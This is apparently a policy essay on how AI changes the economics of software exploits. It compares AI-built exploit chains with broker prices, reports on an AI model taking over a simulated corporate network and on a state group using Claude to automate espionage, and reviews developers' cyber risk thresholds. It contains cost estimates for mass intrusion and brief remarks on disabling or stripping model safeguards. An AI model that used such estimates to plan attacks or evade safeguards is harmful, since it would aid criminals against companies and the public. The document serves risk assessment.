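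Models are needing less guidance. Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that a newer model had exploited a recent version of Chrome with only limited nudges. The exploit covered only the renderer, the part of Chrome that displays web pages, so it wasn't a full chain.

Full chains can still take a lot of human time. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome chain of five flaws that took three months of part-time effort, even though AI did most of the work. Calif, a security company, earned $117,000 in rewards from Google. If "part-time" means one person working half the week, the labour would cost about $62,500 at a full-time rate of $500,000 a year.

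Someone also has to check the results. Anthropic hired security contractors to confirm every flaw by hand before reporting it to the software's maker. An attacker can usually check an exploit by running it, which is much cheaper than judging whether a crash could be turned into an exploit. But an exploit that works in a test may fail on a victim's computer.

A broker's customers pay partly for reliability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that an attacker may get only one attempt, so traded exploits often need to be stable. If each of three exploits in a chain works 90% of the time, the chain works 73% of the time.

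AI can also do some of this work. On a benchmark of 41 known V8 flaws, Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run its own code. For one flaw, its exploit worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits depended on luck.

To calculate the cost of an AI-made exploit, an evaluator can use

*A* = (*Nc* + *Hw*)/*k* + *uT*

where *N* is the number of runs, including failures, *c* the AI charge for each run, *H* the hours of expert work, *w* the hourly wage, *k* the number of exploits that work on real targets, *u* the monthly cost of upkeep and *T* the number of months the attacker needs the exploit.

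If an expert spends five hours testing each of the eight Windows exploits at $250 an hour and finds only four good enough to use, each usable exploit costs ($15,700 + $10,000)/4, or about $6,400, assuming no upkeep. That is more than twice Allodi's average price, so buying would have been cheaper. Paying the expert Conti's wages of about $70 a day lowers the figure only to about $4,000, because the $15,700 is still spread over four exploits instead of eight.

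These assumptions are invented, but they show that small costs can eliminate the saving on n-days. The gap for the Chrome chain is far too large for such costs to close.

Upkeep matters mostly to agencies that need an exploit for a year or more, and AI presumably makes repairs cheaper too. XBOW built its chain from interchangeable parts and had spares ready. When one flaw became unusable, it replaced that part and the chain still worked.

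A criminal may also have to get around a model's safeguards. Xiao and colleagues turned these off when they tested Anthropic's public models, and the best one still couldn't complete a Windows exploit. XBOW's chain used a model anyone could pay for, but a security company may find it easier to use such a model for hacking than a criminal would.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that by June 2026 there was stronger evidence of a large improvement in AI's ability to write exploits than in its ability to find flaws. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead.

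The number of serious flaws found in the software of 21 notable organisations had also jumped, exceeding the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in AI credits to help its partners search their software, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both reduce the time people spend on each flaw, a saving that wouldn't appear on the AI bill.

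Xint's test fills part of this gap because it used the same flaw throughout, so extra spending can't explain the improvement.

Cheaper exploit writing helps attackers only if they have flaws to exploit. The cheapest source of flaws is software makers' patches, which show where the old version was vulnerable. AI is therefore likely to increase attacks on known flaws before it increases attacks with zero-days.

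### Whether exploits now expire sooner

If defenders can also find flaws cheaply, a zero-day may not stay secret for long. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day that buyers should expect to be short-lived because AI models search the affected software so heavily. For a brief period, it is as useful as any other zero-day. d'Antoine, who runs the security company Margin Research, expects that buyers will have to use exploits quickly and that sellers will rely much more on automation.

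The argument is plausible, but d'Antoine supports it mainly with the rising number of disclosed flaws, which doesn't measure how long exploits last. XBOW's experience is more direct evidence, because Google already knew about one of the flaws in its chain. Two other security companies also quickly reproduced the WordPress exploit, while Searchlight Cyber was holding back the details so that sites could update over a weekend. The two companies may have been able to work from the patch, though.

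A shorter life affects buyers very differently. Suppose exploits fail at a constant rate and last *L* on average. A buyer who wants to use one for a period *T* can expect it to work for

*L*(1 − *e*<sup>−*T*/*L*</sup>)

Ablon and Bogart's pre-AI average was 6.9 years. If AI cut that to six months, which is an invented figure, the result would be:

| Buyer | Expected use at 6.9 years | Expected use at six months | Loss |
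|---|---|---|---|
| Gang that needs the exploit for one month | 0.99 months | 0.92 months | 7% |
| Agency that needs it for two years | 20.8 months | 5.9 months | 72% |

The gang would hardly be affected, while the agency should be willing to pay far less for each exploit. But the agency would now need about five exploits instead of 1.3 to keep its access for the full two years, so its total spending would almost double even if the price of each exploit fell by half. An evaluator who saw only the lower price might wrongly conclude that long-term spying had become cheaper.

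### Whether scarce exploits get more expensive

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek of the security company AISLE argues that the best exploits are becoming more valuable. Vlcek reasons that everyone who gives the same model the same simple prompt will find the same flaws, which makes those flaws nearly worthless, while a flaw that only one party can find keeps its value. Vlcek points to brokers' highest offers, which have risen since 2016 and now reach $7–9 million.

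These prices are weak evidence about the effects of AI because they are advertised maximums and mostly rose before models could write serious exploits. Crowdfense's phone offers were the same in early 2026 as in 2024, and Mythos Preview appeared only in April 2026. Vlcek also has a commercial reason to say that flaws other tools miss are precious, because AISLE sells an AI tool for finding them.

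Vlcek and d'Antoine could both be right, but about different exploits. A flaw that a $25 search can find may lose its value within weeks, while a ten-part iPhone chain remains scarce. The important unknown is how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Vlcek says that when AISLE compared different tools on the same code, their findings barely overlapped. If that is typical, zero-days could survive for a long time even if everyone searches with AI.

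In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects attackers and defenders to find the same flaws more often. Until now, each group has examined only a small part of the world's software, so their findings rarely overlapped. AI lets defenders examine nearly all of it. Chauvin, who worked on Epoch AI's assessment, guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed.

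Suppose that defenders find and fix 75% of such flaws, independently of which ones attackers find. An attacker with 20 zero-days would keep five on average. An exploit chain that uses three of them would have only a 1.6% chance of surviving intact, although XBOW showed that an attacker with spare flaws can replace the broken parts. If both sides use the same models, the attacker would probably lose even more.

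Chauvin's percentage is a guess, and much of the world's software hasn't had this kind of review. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it on every device. Chauvin expects a difficult period in 2026 and 2027 because each patch reveals a flaw to attackers, and many users install patches late or never.

### What has happened to attacks and bug bounties

Google's data supports the idea that AI has so far helped attackers more with known flaws than with zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. From January through August, Google counted 141 exploited flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a 67% increase in the monthly rate.

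*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's figure for the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the same months of both years. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days.

This is what one would expect if AI had made n-day exploits much faster to build. It doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and the data can't include zero-day attacks that nobody has noticed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

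AI finds the kinds of flaws that attackers would pay for. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-found flaws in Google's data allow remote code execution. That type had the higher of the two average forum prices in Virus Bulletin's presentation. But attackers rarely seem to use the flaws AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of them, close to the 1.4% that Garrity reported for flaws in general. However, a public list of AI-found flaws mostly shows what defenders found, because attackers don't announce their own discoveries.

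The surge has also made it harder for researchers to report flaws. d'Antoine says Apple paused its bug bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, but press reports describe a limit on submissions rather than a pause. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, Apple introduced a cap on submissions and a 30-day cool-off period in June 2026. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. Apple blocked submissions from one seven-person startup after it reported five flaws this year.

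Prices could rise or fall as a result. A researcher who can't report a flaw to Apple may try to sell it to a broker, which would increase supply and lower prices. A flaw stuck in a queue also stays unfixed for longer, which makes an exploit for it more valuable. But Apple has released some fixes earlier than planned in response to AI tools, so some exploits stop working sooner.

Sale prices could settle much of this argument, but no confirmed price for an exploit sold after 2025 seems to be public. The latest known sales are those Peter Williams made to Operation Zero, and the exploits he sold were stolen.

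New price lists might not help much, because buyers can protect themselves without lowering the advertised price, for example by paying in instalments as Hacking Team did. Suppose a broker offers $1.2 million in 12 monthly payments, starting immediately and ending early if the exploit stops working. The seller can expect to receive about $1.12 million if exploits last 6.9 years on average, but only about $560,000 if they last six months.

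## Which AI cyber capabilities add to what is already for sale

Attackers who want a model to build phishing pages can already buy that service for $120 for ten days. A model that could take control of 1,000 company networks in a week would give them something new, because nobody sells that service. Many other capabilities fall in between, where attackers can buy something similar, but only for a lot of money or from sellers who choose their customers.

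| What the AI can do | Closest product on the market | Who gains most | How much they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build phishing pages or common malware | Phishing kits at $350 a month, malware at up to $85 a month | Beginners with less than $1,000 | A few hundred dollars a month |
| Build exploit chains for browsers and phones | Chains for which a broker offers $1.5–7 million | Criminals with money but no contacts among brokers | Perhaps over $1 million for a Chrome chain; unknown for a phone chain |
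| Exploit a flaw within hours of the patch, or break into thousands of networks at once | None | Anyone who can afford to run the AI | An ability they couldn't have bought |

A capability can move to a different row over time. An exploit for a newly patched flaw may be unobtainable on the first day and widely available on criminal forums a week later. Anthropic allows for this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Its example, according to IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Finding the flaw before it became public would have been a major gain for an attacker, but finding it now is no gain because scanners and existing models can already do it.

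### Phishing kits and common malware

Supporters of the market baseline would say that a model adds almost nothing by replacing a phishing kit. Sceptics could answer that it saves attackers more than the kit's advertised price, because some sellers take the money and deliver nothing. If four in five sellers were cheats, as in Herley and Florêncio's example, a buyer would spend $600 on average to get a working $120 kit. A model would also help people who would never find a criminal forum, but the saving per attacker is still small.

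People who focus on attack costs would look at labour instead. Suppose a criminal wants to send individually tailored messages to 1,000 employees, and each message takes five minutes to write. The work would take about ten working days and cost roughly $700 at Conti's wages, or $21,000 at a lawful security tester's rate. A model can write the messages for very little money, so the same criminal can try many more companies. Phishing also had some of the largest predicted increases in attack volume in SaferAI's study, although the predictions came from simulated experts and are weak evidence.

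The views therefore differ most on the cheapest goods. An assessor who asks only whether a model gives anyone a new ability will ignore these goods and may miss a large rise in ordinary fraud.

### Exploit chains for chosen buyers

XBOW's Chrome exploit chain cost about $52,000, including six days of an expert's time. Buying a similar chain through one broker would cost nearly $1.8 million, assuming Crowdfense's maximum offer plus commission. Compared with what is already for sale, AI gives a new ability to attackers whose budgets fall between those two figures, provided they can find someone nearly as good as XBOW's researcher to direct it.

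Sceptics would put no upper limit on the range, because a gang with $5 million gains just as much if no broker will deal with it. An intelligence agency can already buy such chains, so it gains no new ability. But if it can replace a chain for $52,000, it has little reason to save chains for its most important targets and could use them much more freely.

Criminals have started with easier software. The AI-assisted zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 was a script to bypass two-factor authentication on a popular web-based system administration tool. Google suspected AI because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

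The case also shows why an assessor shouldn't value a capability in isolation. Someone who can bypass two-factor authentication presumably still needs the password, and stolen logins sell for as little as $0.30. The exploit would have made those logins much more useful.

One case can't show how common such exploits are or how much damage they do. A criminal who deleted the explanations and the invented score would be much harder to catch.

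### Exploits on demand

No criminal seller is known to offer a working exploit for any flaw the customer names, a few hours after the patch. Mythos Preview came fairly close to providing this for Windows, at about $750 per flaw attempted, with a 38% chance of success on each.

Getting an exploit up to a week sooner mainly helps attackers who are targeting a particular company that installs fixes within days, and those who want to get into many networks before rival gangs do. A gang that will extort any company loses little by waiting, because companies typically take more than a month to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

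A widely quoted statistic may overstate how much faster attackers have become at exploiting disclosed flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US think tank IAPS, reports that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. If these figures group flaws by disclosure date, part of the fall would have appeared even if attackers had got no faster. The 2018 average could include flaws exploited up to eight years after disclosure, while the April 2026 average could include only those exploited almost at once.

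### Taking over a simulated company network

The best public test of skilled intrusion is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute gave the model access to a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with exploring it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

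The testers allowed 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $2,500 to $12,500. The actual cost is probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because agents mostly reread earlier text, for which Anthropic charges less. Hiring a person for 20 hours costs $5,000 at a lawful tester's rate of $2,000 a day, or $175 at Conti's rate of $70 a day.

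| | Mythos Preview | Lawful tester | Conti employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $2,500–12,500 | $5,000 | $175 |
| Success rate | 30% | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Cost per success | $8,300–41,700 | $5,000 | $175 |

At list prices, the model was therefore no cheaper than people. The comparison favors people because it ignores their failures, and many of Conti's ordinary members may not have been able to do the work at all. The model's success rate is also uncertain, since the results of ten attempts are consistent with a rate from 7% to 65%. At $2,500 an attempt, each success could cost from about $3,800 to $37,500. But the model would have to be many times cheaper to compete with a gang that already employs capable intruders at Conti's wages.

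RAND's OC2 attacker has $10,000, enough for four attempts at $2,500 each. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. But this attacker is a capable professional with several weeks to spare, and could perhaps do the 20 hours of work without help. A novice with $10,000 gains more, because they would otherwise have to find an honest hacker among strangers.

Enough skilled labor is harder to find when the attacker wants many networks at once. Taking over 1,000 networks like this one would take ten people a year, or 20,000 hours in total. An OC3 gang has ten people but only several months. Finishing within a week would take 500 skilled intruders, five times as many people as RAND assumes an OC4 attacker has for a whole operation. Nobody can hire 500 such people for a week at any price.

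With the model, 1,000 attempts would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million and take over about 300 networks, if all were as easy as the simulated one. That is too much for an OC3 gang but about what an OC4 attacker can spend. If prices fell tenfold, as they did in Xint's test on a single Chrome flaw, the cost would be $250,000 to $1.25 million, which well-funded gangs could afford.

The attacker would still need a way in, because the test began inside the network. Brokers advertised access to only about 370 networks in the first quarter of 2026, so the attacker couldn't buy access to 1,000. An exploit for a widely used firewall could provide enough entry points, which is one reason that fast exploit development and automated intrusion are more dangerous together. After 300 successful ransomware attacks, the attacker would also have to negotiate with each victim and launder a lot of money. Sceptics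 would expect negotiation and laundering to become the new bottleneck unless AI can do them too.

Real networks are also harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers before it reached the equipment.

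In other respects the test understates what attackers can do. The model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results. In earlier tests cited by IAPS, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Developers have also built stronger models since April.

Real attacks suggest the same, though none has yet involved thousands of networks. IAPS describes a campaign in early 2026 in which one attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations, broke into hundreds of internal servers and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. A skilled team could have done this without AI, but this attacker worked alone.

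In another case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate 80–90% of a spying operation. Anthropic gave that campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do, but they differed in having an AI agent coordinate the attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that AI adds more risk by speeding up and widening whole attacks than by producing exploits. If so, an assessor who compares models only with exploit prices misses the larger source of added risk.

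### Whether states already had these abilities

James Lewis, writing for the US think tank CEPA, argues that the leading cyber powers have probably had abilities like Mythos Preview's for years, though at greater cost. Lewis thinks their attacks already succeed so often that cheaper ones would add little, and that fear of starting a larger conflict restrains these powers more than technology does.

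The argument is plausible for states like the US, China and Russia, which can already run many large operations a year. But Lewis gives no figures for how often those operations succeed. Being able to attack a few targets also doesn't mean being able to attack thousands.

Cheap AI may change how these states work even if it doesn't let them break into anything they couldn't already reach. IAPS suggests that a state with enough computing power could search a particular target's software for flaws as needed, instead of stockpiling them.

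Most states aren't in this position. Lewis groups countries without dedicated hacking units with poorly resourced criminals, and expects that group to benefit most.

Lewis expects AI to cause a surge in cybercrime because more criminals will be able to find flaws and exploit them before defenders can install fixes. Even on Lewis's account, then, the claim that AI changes little is wrong for criminals. The baseline of what criminals can already buy doesn't include an intelligence agency's abilities unless the agency's tools leak, and leaked tools like the Coruna kit may be out of date by the time criminals get them.

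Lewis thinks the best ransomware gangs already have the skill they need, and that AI will mainly lower their costs and let them operate at a larger scale. The simulated network result somewhat supports this, since a gang with capable staff could do the same work for a few hundred dollars. Lewis's view fits less well with the May 2026 case, in which criminals apparently used AI to make a zero-day.

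### How long criminals have to wait

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so in April 2026 most criminals couldn't use it at any price. Like a broker who vets customers, a company that restricts a model can keep a capability from criminals only until someone else supplies it to them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

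If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, a comparable model became available to download in October or November 2026. In the spring, IAPS used a seven-month lag in general ability to predict that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. Both lags are averages, and the actual lag could be longer for difficult tasks such as taking over a whole network.

An attacker who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and no company monitors it for misuse. The attacker still has to pay for computing, which is a significant cost for 100 million tokens. Even so, an assessor who concludes that a restricted model adds nothing for criminals should treat that conclusion as valid for only about half a year after the model's release.

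OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window". Six months is plenty of time for companies that install fixes promptly, but it won't help those that leave known flaws unfixed.

### What developers' thresholds compare a model with

The major developers publish policies that define how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Some of the policies below compare models with existing tools, but none gives a budget or price for a cyberattack.

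OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

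*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. But OpenAI was still using the existing Critical threshold in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that threshold.

OpenAI has a test that resembles the market baseline. It tracks a type of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it couldn't be caused with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". It suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison. OpenAI doesn't repeat this test in its cyber thresholds, although its High threshold for biological weapons explicitly compares a novice using the model with one using the tools of 2021.

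The difference matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW used to build its Chrome chain. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rated the model High. It helped make something for which a broker offers $1.5 million, but it fell short of Critical, presumably because a person still had to direct it. OpenAI's threshold depends on how much the model can do alone, whereas one based on a market baseline would depend on cost. The need for a person to direct the model matters little to an attacker who can pay an expert for six days.

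Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as compared with "a baseline without generative AI". This is the clearest comparison with existing tools in any of the cyber thresholds. But the threshold doesn't specify a type of attacker, while the company's threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

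The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework, which it published to comply with a California law. Cyber still accounted for more of the changes in the company's latest risk assessment than anything else, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that assessment. Anthropic also treats cyber as a catastrophic risk when lobbying. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal listed large-scale discovery of software flaws as one of four such risks.

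Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but it comes closest of the policies to showing how to write one with a budget. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with "millions of dollars available" and several recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work for which it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

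The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers cyber offence, including the risk that a model makes it much easier for new attackers to get started. But the Code lets the companies that sign it choose their own thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the requirement that they set "clear and measurable thresholds" and justify them.

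| Policy | Cyber threshold | Budget or price | Comparison with existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical | None; cost is a factor in choosing which risks to track | Tools of 2021, when choosing which risks to track |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | One level | None | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Only for novel biological and chemical weapons | Only for those weapons, with AI models of 2023 |
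| EU Code of Practice | Each company sets its own | Left to each company | Left to each company |

To use prices, OpenAI would need to say what it costs to scale an attack without AI, and how far AI must lower that cost to count as removing a bottleneck. It could also define "hardened" by price, for example as any system for which brokers offer at least $250,000. That definition would be easy to check but would give strange results. WordPress would count as twice as hard as Microsoft's mail server, mostly because so many sites run it, and the firewalls through which criminals break into company networks wouldn't count as hardened.

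Google DeepMind has less to add, because its researchers have already estimated what each stage of an attack costs without AI. It would still have to name the attackers it is worried about and give each a budget. Anthropic would first need a cyber threshold. It could adapt its threshold for novel weapons by asking whether a gang with $1 million could use the model to build a phone exploit chain that no broker would sell to the gang.

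Companies that sign the EU Code could use attacker budgets in their risk assessments without any change to the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) quotes a measure directing them to consider "model-independent data" when they identify risks, and market prices seem to fit that description. But if one company assumes an attacker with $10,000 and another assumes $1 million, a regulator couldn't compare their results. Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to specify the attacker, the techniques and the likely damage in each scenario, but it doesn't list the attacker's budget.

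They would also have to agree on a date for the comparison. Anthropic's jailbreak scale compares a model with whatever is widely available now, including other models. This is sensible for deciding whether a particular jailbreak matters, but it can hide gradual change. If five models in a row each cut the cost of an attack by 20%, the cost falls by 67% in total, but an assessor who compares each model only with the one before will never measure a fall of more than 20%.
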